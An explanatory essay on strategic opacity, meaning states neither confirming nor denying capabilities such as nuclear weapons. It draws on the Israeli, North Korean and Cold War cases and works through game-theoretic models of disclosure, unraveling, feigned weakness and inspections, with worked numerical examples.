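# Strategic Opacity About a State's Own Capabilities

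## What is strategic opacity, and how does it differ from secrecy and bluffing?

Strategic opacity is a state's deliberate policy of neither proving nor disproving that it has a particular capability, usually a weapon, so that others stay in doubt. Israel is the standard example. Since the 1960s its governments have declined to say whether the country has nuclear weapons, a policy known as amimut, Hebrew for opacity. The policy was still in force in April 2026, when The Algemeiner's *How Israel’s Shift from ‘Deliberate Ambiguity’ to ‘Selective Disclosure’* (2026) argued for replacing it. Most writing on the subject comes from the study of nuclear strategy and arms control. The same choice could arise with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, if a government wanted to keep rivals unsure how far its laboratories had progressed.

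The term "strategic ambiguity" is used for different things. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) uses it for a small country's refusal to allow weapons inspections, while writers on American foreign policy use it for Washington's reluctance to say whether it would fight for Taiwan. Calling the first "opacity" avoids confusing the two.

A state practises strategic opacity when others know there is a question about its capability and it could help settle that question but chooses not to. For a nuclear weapon, the obvious way to settle it is a test. Choi (2017), in *Opaque Nuclear Strategy*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, summarises an older article by Avner Cohen and Benjamin Frankel that divides the American wartime bomb project into eight steps, from the first reactor to deployed weapons. The fourth step is a full-scale test followed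 by a political declaration, and opaque states either stop before it or skip it.

It is harder for a state to prove that it lacks a capability than that it has one. It can show that it has a bomb by detonating one, but showing inspectors an empty building doesn't rule out a bomb somewhere else. The definition therefore requires only that the state could *help* to settle the question. Whether the state's silence is a choice is harder to establish, because outsiders can see the silence but have to guess at the reason for it. A government may keep quiet as a matter of policy, because its ministries disagree, or because its officials treat everything as secret.

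### Basic concepts

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by leading the attacker to expect that it will cost more than it gains. In the traditional theory, as *Israel’s nuclear amimut policy and its consequences* puts it, a state deters by credibly communicating both its capabilities and its intent. Deterrence by doubt requires less. The attacker holds back because it cannot rule out that the target is armed. Suppose that an attacker gains *a* from striking an unarmed target and pays an extra cost *c* if the target turns out to be armed. If *p* is the probability that the target is armed, the attack is worth *a* − *pc* on average, and the attacker does better to stay at home once *p* exceeds *a*/*c*. Where the cost is ten times the gain, any chance above one in ten is enough. (These are the payoffs that Baliga and Sjöström use, without the complications they add.)

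A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Choi gives the example of Israel's strike on Iraq while Iraq was still trying to develop nuclear weapons. A state building an arsenal is therefore in most danger before the arsenal is ready, when evidence of the programme may provoke an attack that the finished weapons would have deterred.

Private information is whatever one side knows and the other does not. It is hard if a state can prove it to others, for example by letting inspectors in, and soft if the state cannot prove it, as with what its leader wants. Much of the theory depends on this distinction. Baliga and Sjöström treat a small country's weapons as hard information and its leader's character as soft, because inspectors can find out whether he is armed but not whether he would share the weapons with terrorists. They also assume that inspectors never make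 mistakes, an open simplification meant to isolate the strategic problem.

Real inspectors do worse. In January 2004 Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited North Korea's nuclear centre at Yongbyon with a small unofficial American delegation. He told the US Senate what he had and had not been able to establish in *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea* (Hecker, 2004). His hosts claimed that they had removed 8,000 spent fuel rods from a storage pool to extract the plutonium. Many of the canisters in the pool were open or missing, but some were still closed, so they let him pick a closed one at random and open it under water, and it was empty. That was good evidence that the rods had left the pool, though they might have been moved to another store.

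The plutonium was less conclusive evidence. Officials handed Hecker a glass jar that they said held 200 grams of plutonium metal. It was fairly heavy and slightly warm in an unheated building, and a radiation counter responded to the box it came in. But he could not say definitively that it was plutonium, because he had no instruments for the few simple tests that would have settled the question. Proving that the metal was new would also have required measuring the ratio of two isotopes. Whether a fact can be verified thus depends partly on the equipment and access that the other side allows.

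Verification means checking whether a state keeps a commitment, either by agreed means, usually inspections, or by national means, such as satellites. It can establish only hard information. An inspector can count canisters but can at most infer what a government intends to do with their contents.

### Secrecy, deception and bluffing

Under plain secrecy, others do not know that there is anything to ask about. The Israeli scholar Avner Cohen notes in *Israel* that no Western intelligence service detected the full scope of Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991. Any parts of the programme that nobody suspected raised no doubts and could not deter anyone. Once a leak or a satellite photograph raises the question, the government has to confirm, deny or say nothing, and only then can it be opaque.

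In practice, opacity and secrecy overlap. South Africa built nuclear weapons without declaring them. Until it announced their dismantlement, according to Choi, other countries were unsure whether to regard it even as a potential nuclear state. Some governments suspected enough to ask, so South Africa's silence was opacity towards them and secrecy towards the rest. An opaque state also keeps ordinary secrets, which may include the number and design of its weapons, even where their existence is an open question.

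Deception means planting a false belief, so an armed state that says it has no weapons is attempting to deceive, whether or not anyone believes it. The literature is not quite consistent on whether opacity includes such denials. Cohen and Frankel's marks of opaque proliferation, as Choi lists them, include the absence of tests, of nuclear threats and of a military doctrine for nuclear weapons, but also the denial of possession. Yet Cohen, in *Israel's NC3 Profile*, describes Israel as neither confirming nor denying possession. The second description fits the definition better, because strategic opacity consists in withholding an answer and a flat denial gives one.

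A state bluffs when it claims strength it does not have and tries to convince others that the claim is true. An unarmed state that practises opacity makes no claim at all; it declines to show that it has no weapons and lets others draw their own conclusions. Both may have the same effect on a nervous neighbour, but a bluffing state that is exposed is shown to have lied, which makes its next threat less credible as well. The opaque state has told no lie, although it may struggle to convince anyone that it is unarmed when it finally decides to disclose this.

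The table sets what a state has against what others believe.

| | Others largely believe that it is armed | Others are unsure, or believe that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| **The state is armed** | Israel has never acknowledged an arsenal that friends and foes alike take for granted. | North Korea in January 2004 claimed a nuclear deterrent that its American visitors could not confirm. |
| **The state is not armed** | Iraq in 2002 had no weapons of mass destruction, while the US government and many others believed that it did. | Most countries are in this position, and nobody asks them for proof. |

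North Korea's place in the upper row is provisional because it was uncertain whether the country had nuclear weapons. The US Central Intelligence Agency thought at the time that it might already have one or two crude ones, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 21 January 2004* (2004).

Strategic opacity does not correspond to any single cell of the table, because a state may practise it with or without weapons, and what others believe does not reveal how they came to believe it. The belief about Iraq could have come from a bluff, from deliberate opacity, or from foreign analysts who disbelieved a true denial, and historians dispute which it was. Israel only just meets the definition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Israel's Nuclear Ambiguity* describes the arsenal as something that everyone already believes in, so the policy can preserve little doubt about its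 existence. Israel still withholds official confirmation and reliable information about the size and composition of the force. An account of why the policy matters therefore has to explain what acknowledgement would add to such a widely held belief.

### Doubt about intentions

All the cases so far involve doubt about what a state has. Ambiguity of intention is doubt about what a state would do with forces that everybody knows it has. Two well-known examples come from the United States.

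Under its doctrine of "calculated ambiguity", the United States left open whether it would answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons, which everyone knew it had. *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan, 2000) examined the doctrine as it stood at the end of the 1990s. In 1996 Defense Secretary William Perry declined to specify the response and promised only that it would be "absolutely overwhelming" and "devastating". Two years later his successor, William Cohen, explained that the purpose was to keep a potential adversary unsure of what the United States would do.

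The name comes from James Baker, secretary of state during the 1991 Gulf War, when American policy came close to bluffing. President George H. W. Bush had privately decided against using nuclear weapons, even in reply to a chemical or biological attack. He and his national security adviser later wrote that they had avoided making nuclear threats, spoken or unspoken, and had left the matter ambiguous in public. Bush's silence was not a bluff, because he claimed nothing. But Sagan found that other American officials had suggested nuclear retaliation in stronger terms, and those hints are hard to call anything but bluffs, since the president had already ruled out a nuclear response. Baker believed the policy had deterred Saddam Hussein from using his chemical and biological weapons. Sagan reviewed the evidence and concluded that nobody knows what effect the nuclear threats had, if any.

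The other example is Taiwan. For decades the United States has avoided a firm commitment to defend the island against China. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* models this policy formally. In the model, declaring neutrality invites a Chinese attack, while promising protection tempts Taiwan to spend less on its own defence. Deterrence is strongest when the American position is ambiguous in Daniel Ellsberg's technical sense, meaning that observers cannot even assign a probability to the outcome. China then behaves as if the United States would fight, and Taiwan as if it would not. This result describes players in a model and is not evidence of what leaders in Beijing or Taipei believe.

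Doubt about intentions differs from strategic opacity in two ways that affect any attempt to remove it. Intentions are soft information, so no inspection could establish what an American president would do, and he may not know himself. Stating an intention can also change it, whereas announcing an arsenal does not change what is in it. Sagan describes a "commitment trap" in which a president who has threatened nuclear retaliation may feel compelled to carry it out to protect his reputation, even if he would otherwise have chosen not to.

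### One posture, several audiences

The Taiwan model depends on two governments reading the same American posture in opposite ways. States that are opaque about their capabilities are in a similar position, because they can seldom show their forces to one government without risking that others will find out. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) models a country with two possible enemies. One is inclined to attack if the country is weak, and the other is inclined to attack pre-emptively if the country is developing a strong military. Proof of strength would therefore discourage the first enemy but provoke the second, and proof of weakness would do the reverse. Keeping both in doubt can be an equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by changing course alone, depending on how hawkish the enemies are and how good their intelligence services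 are. Allies and the public at home are audiences too, and what reassures them may alarm an enemy.

### A test case: the North Korean remark

A single foreign government can also react to the same news in more than one way, which worried the North Korean officials who received the American visitors in 2004. Vice Minister Kim Gye Gwan told the visitors that if they reported back that his country already had nuclear weapons, "this may cause the U.S. to act against us". Baliga and Sjöström quote the remark in a footnote as evidence that North Korea had a policy of ambiguity and that the policy protected it against sanctions.

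In context, the remark supports neither half of that reading. As Hecker reports it, Kim feared that Washington would use the visitors' findings as a pretext for an attack; he was not defending a policy of ambiguity or talking about sanctions. North Korea was also trying to be believed at the time. It had announced that it was extracting plutonium to strengthen its "deterrent", and Hecker's impression was that officials had invited the delegation because they suspected that the Americans did not believe them. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea* (2004), a report by two staff members who were on the trip, Kim promised more transparency and claimed outright to have weapons of mass destruction, then added that "we leave the conclusions to your side". When Hecker shared his findings before leaving, his hosts said that they had hoped for something more definite.

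A government that fears the consequences of disclosure may still disclose. Kim's remark is evidence of a motive for opacity, but North Korea still disclosed information about its plutonium.

Hecker told his hosts that a deterrent requires at least three abilities: making plutonium metal, designing and building a nuclear device, and fitting the device to a missile or other means of delivery. He had seen good evidence of the first and none of the others. When he asked to meet people who could discuss them, an official said he would try, then reported that evening that there was not enough time. Hecker observed that the word "deterrent" had been used throughout in a very ambiguous manner. This case looks close to meeting the definition of strategic opacity, since everyone knew the question and North Korea could have done more to answer it. It is less certain that North Korea chose not to. The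 shortage of time may have been real, and there may have been no working device to discuss, in which case Kim's claim was a bluff.

Kim categorically denied any uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb, and the visitors could not check his claim. If the denial was false, it was deception. Within one week, therefore, North Korea was fairly open about its plutonium, probably opaque about its weapon and possibly deceptive about its uranium. The label "opaque" applies to a particular capability at a particular time, and it can stop applying, as when North Korea later tested nuclear weapons openly.

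## Why would a state stay silent when it could prove what it has?

North Korean officials had something to prove to a sceptical audience, so they opened a fuel canister for Hecker, as economic theory would predict. If every strong state offered proof in this way, rivals would have good reason to assume that any silent state was weak, and strategic opacity would not protect any state for long.

Economists call this process unraveling and first worked it out for markets. In Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable. Harbaugh and To (2005), who trace the result to Milgrom, Sanford Grossman and several others, explain that a party has to disclose even bad news because its audience will otherwise imagine something worse.

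### How silence unravels

Suppose states range evenly in strength from 0 to 100. Each knows its own strength and can prove it at no cost. A rival treats each state according to its best estimate of that state's strength, so every state wants to look strong.

If states' strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every state stays silent, a rival will estimate each one's strength at 50. Any state above 50 then does better by proving its strength. Once those states do, the rival knows the silent ones lie between 0 and 50 and lowers its estimate to 25. States between 25 and 50 now gain by proving their strength, which lowers the estimate to 12.5, and so on until only a state at 0 has nothing to gain. The rival ends up knowing every state's strength without demanding proof.

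If a state loses 10 points by proving its strength, it discloses only when its strength minus 10 exceeds what the rival would assume from its silence. If all states start out silent, those above 60 disclose, and the rival's estimate for the rest drops to 30. States above 40 then disclose, followed by those above 30 and those above 25, in ever smaller steps until the cut-off settles at 20. A state at exactly 20 gains nothing by disclosing, because it would be left with 10, which is also the average strength of the silent states. In general, the cut-off *t* solves *t* − *c* = *t*/2, where *c* is the loss from disclosing, so *t* is twice *c*. If *c* is 50 or more, no state discloses.

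A silent state passes for a 10, whether it is actually at 5 or at 18. The state at 18 would rather the rival knew the truth, but it stays silent because proof would leave it with only 8.

### Why unraveling fails between states

A state that reveals a weapon may help its rivals to counter or copy it, whereas a car dealer loses nothing by publishing a good test report. If a state can disable an enemy's missiles through a flaw in their software, for example, the enemy could learn from a demonstration that there is a flaw to fix. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of technology and arms control, points out that even demonstrating compliance with an agreement could expose other capabilities to spies if the technology is closely tied into the rest of a country's forces and economy.

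A strong state probably loses more by disclosing than a weak one, since it has more to give away. If disclosure took away half of every state's strength, even a state at 100 would be left with 50, which is no better than the average for staying silent. The strongest states would then have no more reason to disclose than the weakest.

Unraveling also requires the rival to know that a silent state could have proved its case. The rival often cannot know this when the state's case is that it has no weapons, because absence is hard to prove. States with something to hide can then stay silent and be mistaken for states that cannot prove their innocence. Suppose the scale from 0 to 100 now measures harmlessness instead of strength, proof is free again, and half of all states cannot produce it. The rival cannot tell these states from the ones that keep quiet on purpose, so its estimate for a silent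 state settles at about 41, and every state less harmless than that stays silent.

Proof of a weapon may also persuade a rival that its owner has dangerous aims, and no inspection can show otherwise. Bernard Brodie, an early theorist of nuclear strategy, considered displays of capability generally free of the political risks that often come with displays of purpose (*Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*). That is easier to accept when an established power shows off a new bomber than when a distrusted government reveals its first bomb. Trager (2010) observes in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that states may arm, change their alliances or strike first when they come to see another state as hostile. In his model, a determined state sometimes declines to communicate its intentions even though it could and doing so would avoid a war.

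In the simple example, a state faces only one rival, and appearing stronger to that rival is always better for the state. Hummel's country has two possible enemies, and evidence that would calm one would alarm the other, so there is no single ranking of what is best to reveal. Revealing intentions can raise the same problem. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hid how firmly Germany was backing Austria against Serbia. Austria needed to know, but he feared that if the truth came out, Germany would look like the aggressor to both the Social Democrats at home and the British public.

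### Who gains from doubt

Complete unraveling may leave everyone worse off. Sobel (1992), in *How (and When) to Communicate with Enemies*, imagines two countries in an arms race. An attack succeeds if the attacker has more weapons, and a failed attack is very costly. If neither country knows how many weapons the other has, both may hesitate to attack. If they can prove the size of their arsenals, a well-armed country has reason to do so to deter weaker opponents. Its rival then takes silence for weakness, and both countries end up disclosing. The stronger one then knows that it would win, so an attack occurs in almost all circumstances. Before either country knows how well armed it will be, both would therefore expect to do better if neither could prove its strength.

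In a hypothetical example, each country's strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and defeat is nine times as bad as victory is good. The example considers only whether the first country attacks the second, which it does if it is at least 90 per cent sure of winning. If it doesn't know the second country's strength, it attacks only when its own is above 90, which happens one time in ten. Under full disclosure, it attacks whenever it is stronger, which happens half the time.

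| Strength of the target | Chance of attack under doubt | Chance of attack under full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 80% |
| 50 | 10% | 50% |
| 95 | 10% | 5% |

Weak states gain most from deterrence by doubt, in which uncertainty about a state's strength discourages attackers. Very strong states have no interest in preserving this doubt, because it leads a few overconfident opponents to attack them who would have held back had they known their strength. Once countries with a strength above 90 disclose it, an attacker knows that the silent ones are below 90 and needs a strength of only 81 to be confident of beating them. Countries between 81 and 90 then prefer to disclose too, and as this process repeats, the weak gradually lose their protection.

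### Bargaining and misrepresentation

Sobel's countries can only attack or refrain. Governments can also bargain, and Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that shared information then leads to a settlement instead of the attack it causes in Sobel's example. Suppose that two states dispute 100 square kilometres, that both know the first has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, and that fighting would cost each of them the equivalent of 10 square kilometres. War is then worth 60 to the first and 20 to the second, so both would do better with any division that gives the first between 60 and 80. In Fearon's framework, states that shared what they knew would find such a division.

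The two results rest on different assumptions about what a stronger state can promise. Fearon treats the inability to make binding commitments as a separate cause of war. States may be unable to reach a settlement because one of them would later have an incentive to break it. In that case, proof of strength does not bring peace, and a weak state has reason to fear such proof.

Fearon argues that states don't share information even when a deal is possible because each wants a good deal as well as peace, which gives it an incentive to misrepresent its position. In his model, one state decides how much to take and the other decides whether to resist. If the second can announce beforehand what it would fight for, and loses nothing by doing so, it will say whatever will make the first take the least. The first state knows this and ignores the announcement. Something similar happened in July 1914,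 when the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning made little impression in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted some bluster from St Petersburg.

A state cannot prove its willingness to fight, so unraveling, which depends on proof, cannot reveal it. States can make their statements more believable by backing them with burdensome actions, such as mobilising troops, but mobilising as a signal may itself raise the risk of war.

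Weapons are different because a state can often prove that it has them. Fearon points out that it may still have an incentive to conceal them, since disclosure may leave it militarily vulnerable or spoil its chance of a successful first strike. His example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, and most European observers agreed, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Such a gap could arise from information that one side kept to itself. But Fearon acknowledges that the theory behind this incentive had not been worked out. It has to explain why a strong state would give up the better bargain it could get by proving its strength.

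### Feigning weakness

*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) offers one explanation, starting with China's entry into the Korean War. In autumn 1950, American officials had to judge whether China would fight to stop United Nations forces from taking North Korea. China issued warnings but made few visible preparations. In late November, the American command estimated that at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 UN troops. China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, marching them over mountain roads and hiding them by day. They defeated the offensive that General Douglas MacArthur launched on 24 November. If China had revealed these troops earlier, it might have stopped the advance without a battle.

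Revealing the troops might also have led to their loss, because UN aircraft could have attacked them before they reached the front. The United States could have responded by committing more of its own forces. A state in this position wants its opponent to think it is strong during negotiations but weak if war comes.

In Slantchev's model, a state that may be strong or weak demands a share of a disputed prize. Its opponent can accept the demand or fight, and it can pay to arm before fighting. Arming is worth the expense only against a strong state. Suppose arming costs a tenth of the prize and lowers a strong state's chance of victory by 20 percentage points, but a weak state's by only 5. The opponent then arms only if it believes the chance that the state is strong is above one in three.

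A large demand reveals that a state is strong, and an opponent that refuses it will arm. So a strong state sometimes makes the same modest demand as a weak one. If the opponent initially thinks the state is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong state does this half the time. One in three modest demands then comes from a strong state, and the opponent can still justify not arming.

In the model, feints become less common as surprise becomes more valuable, because an opponent with more to lose from being unprepared arms on a weaker suspicion. If arming lowered the strong state's chances by 30 points instead of 20, the opponent would arm once the probability that the state was strong passed one in five, and the strong state could feign weakness only a quarter of the time.

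The result undermines unraveling at its first step, because the states with the most favorable information may be the ones that withhold it. Slantchev applies the same reasoning to secret defensive alliances. A secret alliance cannot deter an enemy, but it leaves the enemy less prepared if war breaks out. Lindsey (2018), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, extends the argument to weak states, which also benefit if an uninformed opponent chooses the wrong military strategy.

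The Korean case is weaker support than it first appears. In a second version of the model, Slantchev lets both sides choose how hard to fight. In the equilibria he selects, the opponent always accepts the modest demand, so a feint never leads to a surprise battle like the one in November 1950. He suspects that this is a quirk of the formula he used for war. Scholars also disagree about whether Beijing wanted to deter the Americans at all. Some believe it was eager to fight, which Slantchev denies. If they are right, its secrecy needs no special explanation.

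### Which secrets are worth revealing?

Slantchev considers states in a crisis. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) suggest that the balance between concealing and revealing may be different over years of peacetime rivalry. They study what they call clandestine capabilities, which may stop working altogether once an adversary understands them. A new tank still works after the enemy has heard of it, but a method of jamming missiles may not. Green and Long argue that states will sometimes reveal such capabilities for political gain, though scholars had mostly assumed they would always hide them. In their account, whether a state reveals one depends largely on two variables.

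Whether a state should reveal a capability depends on how unique it is and how well the adversary could respond. A state with other ways of doing the same job can do without this one, and a weakness that would take the adversary a decade to repair is safer to expose than one that would take a week. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast interview, Long explained that a state can freely reveal a replaceable capability that is hard to counter but should keep a unique one secret if it is easy to counter. He doubted that disclosure in a crisis achieves much unless it secures a lasting political gain, because the adversary can back down, repair the weakness and return two years later.

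Green and Long's main evidence is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States could track the submarines but kept this secret, because tracking gave it warning of a major war that it could hardly get elsewhere and it expected the Soviets to find a remedy easily. A spy ring around John Walker, who served in the US Navy, then gave the secret away. The Soviet Union developed missiles of much longer range and kept its submarines nearer home, where it could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its ability to track them, and this time its admirals told Congress so openly, because they had become confident that Soviet industry would struggle to build quieter submarines whatever it learned. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that the problem was too hard to solve.

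The Soviet response to Walker's information is good evidence that disclosure can harm a state, because Washington did not choose the moment. The evidence that disclosure helped the United States in the 1980s is weaker. Long considers it "fairly effective", but Soviet naval decisions had many causes. The earlier period was also not entirely secretive. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official American statements since 1970 would have led a reasonable analyst to infer that Soviet missile submarines were targets. The intention was therefore fairly plain before the United States advertised the capability.

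Shorter cases in an earlier essay, Green and Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), fit the two variables. According to East German intelligence sources, an American programme of the early 1980s called CANOPY WING could interfere with Soviet military command systems. The Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily, and Washington kept quiet. In 1983, Washington released intercepted Soviet voice messages to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The ability to intercept these messages was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures.

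These examples are all American, and some of the details come from intelligence sources that are hard to check. The sample is also skewed because it omits the best-kept secrets. CANOPY WING may have been plain secrecy rather than opacity. The two variables still apply to opacity, because they determine what a state would lose by answering.

A state can also reveal only part of what it has. Green and Long describe how the United States let the Soviets learn in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft worked, but fed them false information about how they worked. In a 1988 assessment, the CIA found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), reviewing their article in *Article Review 145*, similarly argues that a navy can show that it can hit ships at long range without publishing the missile's technical details. He adds that a weapon too secret to practise with may perform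 badly in war. Partial disclosure is harder when the dispute is over whether a weapon exists at all, as with a first nuclear bomb.

### When would a strong, a middling or a weak state choose opacity?

A strong state's choice depends on how strong its rivals already think it is. If its strength is 90 and they estimate 85, proof can gain it only 5 points, so disclosure is not worthwhile if it would lose 10 points by it. Opacity also makes sense if its advantage would disappear once exposed and it has no substitute, or if war is likely enough that surprise is worth more than a better bargain. If none of these conditions holds, it should disclose, and delay only if its weapons are unfinished and might attract a preventive attack.

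Whether a middling state should disclose depends on what stronger states do. While they stay silent, it can do the same and leave rivals unsure how strong it is. In the version of Sobel's example above, even a country at 85 prefers this. Once stronger states disclose, rivals begin to mistake it for a weak state, and it should disclose too unless proving its strength would hurt it more than being underestimated. It may also stay opaque because it has enough weapons to alarm one neighbour but too few to deter another.

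A weak state gains from opacity whenever its rivals overestimate it, but their doubt lasts only if some stronger states also have reasons to stay silent, or some harmless states cannot prove they are harmless. Rivals must also have much to lose from attacking a state that turns out to be strong. If defeat in Sobel's example were only as bad as victory is good, an attacker would need to be just 50 per cent sure of winning, and the chance of attack when rivals are unsure of the state's strength would rise from 10 per cent to 50 per cent. These calculations take a state's strength as given, but a government that expects doubt to protect it may decide not to build the weapons at all.

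## Can doubt take the place of weapons?

Rivals can also work out that doubt gives a government a reason not to build weapons. If they conclude that opaque states never arm, the doubt disappears and no longer protects those states. Some of the states that refuse inspections must therefore be armed for the doubt to last, so doubt can only partly replace weapons. Baliga and Sjöström, unlike Sobel, let a weak state choose whether to arm, and they show that forcing inspections on it can make it more likely to arm. They also identify the conditions under which both sides are better off without inspections.

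### The players and their choices

A is a big power that everyone knows to have advanced weapons. B is a small power that starts with none. They move in this order:

1. A learns how much it would gain by attacking B, and B learns whether it is "normal" or "crazy". Neither can prove this to the other.
2. A may send B a message, which costs nothing and binds nobody.
3. B decides whether to invest in weapons. The investment may fail, and only B finds out.
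4. B decides whether to admit inspectors, who make no mistakes and publish what they find.
5. A decides whether to attack.

A crazy B is still rational, but it wants different things from a normal B and might, for instance, share its weapons with terrorists. It therefore does A more harm if it stays armed, and it also values the weapons more.

The table gives the payoffs, leaving out what B spends on weapons and inspections.

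| | B is armed | B is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | A gets *a* − *c*; B gets γ − α | A gets *a*; B gets −α |
| **A does not attack** | A gets −*d*; B gets 0 if normal and a benefit if crazy | Both get 0 |

Baliga and Sjöström use only letters, so these numbers are hypothetical. A's gain from attacking, *a*, is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If B is armed, attacking reduces that gain by *c* = 0.8. Leaving an armed B alone lowers A's payoff by *d*, which is 0.4 if B is normal and 0.9 if B is crazy. One B in ten is crazy. An attack lowers B's payoff by α = 1.1, but weapons restore γ = 1 of that. Investing in weapons lowers B's payoff by 0.24 and succeeds half the time. The direct burden of inspections is close to zero.

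A can be a dove, an opportunist or a hawk. A dove has a negative *a* and would not attack even an unarmed B. An opportunist has an *a* between 0 and 0.35 and attacks only if B is unarmed. A hawk has an *a* above 0.35 and would attack if it knew that B was armed but had learned nothing more about B's character. The threshold is 0.35 because an A with that knowledge loses 0.45 on average by leaving B alone (a tenth of 0.9 plus nine-tenths of 0.4) and gets *a* − 0.8 by attacking. In the example, 50 per cent of possible As are doves, 17.5 per cent are opportunists and 32.5 per cent are hawks.

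### Why inspections lead B to arm

Suppose that B cannot hide anything and that normal Bs do not arm. An unarmed B then faces attack from every opportunist and hawk, or half of all As, so it expects to lose 0.55. An armed B would look crazy, and A would attack it if *a* were above −0.1, which is true 55 per cent of the time. But an armed B loses only 0.1 in an attack, so its expected loss is 0.055.

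Having weapons therefore saves B 0.495. An investment succeeds half the time, so it is worth about 0.248. That is slightly more than its cost of 0.24, so a normal B invests after all. Once normal Bs also arm, having weapons no longer shows that a state is crazy, so only hawks attack an armed B, and B gains even more from investing. A crazy B always invests because it has more to gain from weapons.

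In the resulting equilibrium, every B invests, and the half that end up armed invite the inspectors in. A treats a refusal as proof that B is unarmed, much as in the unraveling argument.

The problem arises because A cannot promise to leave an unarmed B alone. If an inspection shows that B has no weapons, an opportunist also learns that it can attack with few losses.

### Why an armed state might hide its weapons

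Baliga and Sjöström show that the same game has another equilibrium, which they call full ambiguity, where B never admits inspectors. An unarmed B refuses because inspectors would find that it has no weapons. An armed B could deter the opportunists by showing its weapons, but A does not expect any B to do this and would assume that one that did was crazy. In the example, A attacks a silent B 48 per cent of the time and would attack a B that revealed its weapons 55 per cent of the time.

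B stays silent only if A believes there is at least a 72 per cent chance that a B that reveals its weapons is crazy. If A instead assumed that the weapons belonged to a typical armed B, it would attack only about 38 per cent of the time, and B would do better to show them. Baliga and Sjöström defend A's suspicion with a standard test for surprising moves, which is to consider who would gain most from one. The crazy type gains more whenever disclosure reduces the risk of attack, because it also benefits from keeping its weapons in peacetime.

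They also sketch a version that does not depend on suspicion. Some As might be "tough doves", which would leave an unarmed B alone but attack an armed one even if they thought no worse of its character. An armed B would then have reason to hide its weapons from them.

If attacking an armed B would hurt A more than leaving it armed, even when B is crazy, revealing weapons could only discourage an attack. Full disclosure would then be the only equilibrium. Opacity therefore requires some owners to be so dangerous that A would rather fight them than leave them armed.

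### How much arming does doubt require?

A's decision to attack cannot depend on whether B has weapons that A cannot see. Such weapons are useful to a normal B only for fighting back, so their value depends on how likely A is to attack. Investing produces weapons half the time, and the weapons save B 1 if A attacks, so investing is worth 0.5*q* when A attacks with probability *q*. At a cost of 0.24, B is indifferent about investing when *q* is 0.48. Baliga and Sjöström call this figure the normalised cost of arming, which is the cost of investing divided by both the chance of success and the amount the weapons save in a war.

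There must also be a level of *a* at which A is indifferent, and it separates the As that attack from those that don't. If *x* is the share of normal Bs that invest, B is armed with probability 0.05 + 0.45*x*, where the 0.05 comes from crazy Bs. Attacking gives A a payoff of *a* − 0.8(0.05 + 0.45*x*), and leaving B alone gives −(0.045 + 0.18*x*). The two are equal when *a* = 0.18*x* − 0.005.

For A to attack 48 per cent of the time, this dividing line must lie at 0.04, which makes *x* equal to 0.25. If more than a quarter of normal Bs invested, A would attack less often and investing would no longer be worthwhile. If fewer did, A would attack more often and all normal Bs would want to invest.

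| | Opacity | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal B invests** | 25% | 100% |
| **B ends up armed** | 16% | 50% |
| **A attacks if B is unarmed** | 48% | 50% |
| **A attacks if B is armed** | 48% | 32.5% |
| **A attacks overall** | 48% | 41% |

Opacity cuts the share of armed Bs by about two-thirds, yet it leads to more attacks. Doubt deters only two As in a hundred from attacking an unarmed B. An armed B is much worse off under opacity, because many opportunists that would have left it alone now attack without knowing it is armed. In this example, opacity reduces arming mainly because hidden weapons deter so little that fewer states find them worth buying.

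Every type of A still prefers opacity. An A that never attacks expects to suffer 0.09 from B's weapons under opacity and 0.225 under disclosure. A hawk attacks either way, but under opacity it is less likely to meet an armed opponent, so its expected extra loss falls from 0.40 to 0.13. Opportunists would like to know whether B is armed, but they gain more from fewer Bs being armed.

A normal B also prefers opacity, but only slightly, with an expected loss of 0.528 compared with 0.531 under disclosure. Its savings on weapons slightly outweigh the added risk of attack. A crazy B would usually prefer disclosure, because it arms in either case and would like to deter the opportunists. So when Baliga and Sjöström call opacity better for both countries, they do not mean that it makes war less likely.

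### What changes when weapons are cheaper

If the normalised cost of arming falls from 0.48 to 0.43, a smaller danger is enough for B to justify investing. About 81 per cent of normal Bs then invest under opacity, and 41 per cent of all Bs end up armed, compared with 50 per cent under disclosure. Opacity no longer prevents much arming, and A still does not know whether B is armed.

Hawks and doves still prefer it. They would act the same way whatever the inspectors found, so the information is of no use to them and they want only to keep B unarmed. Opportunists would use the information, and in the example those with *a* between 0.07 and 0.21 would now accept more arming in return for inspections.

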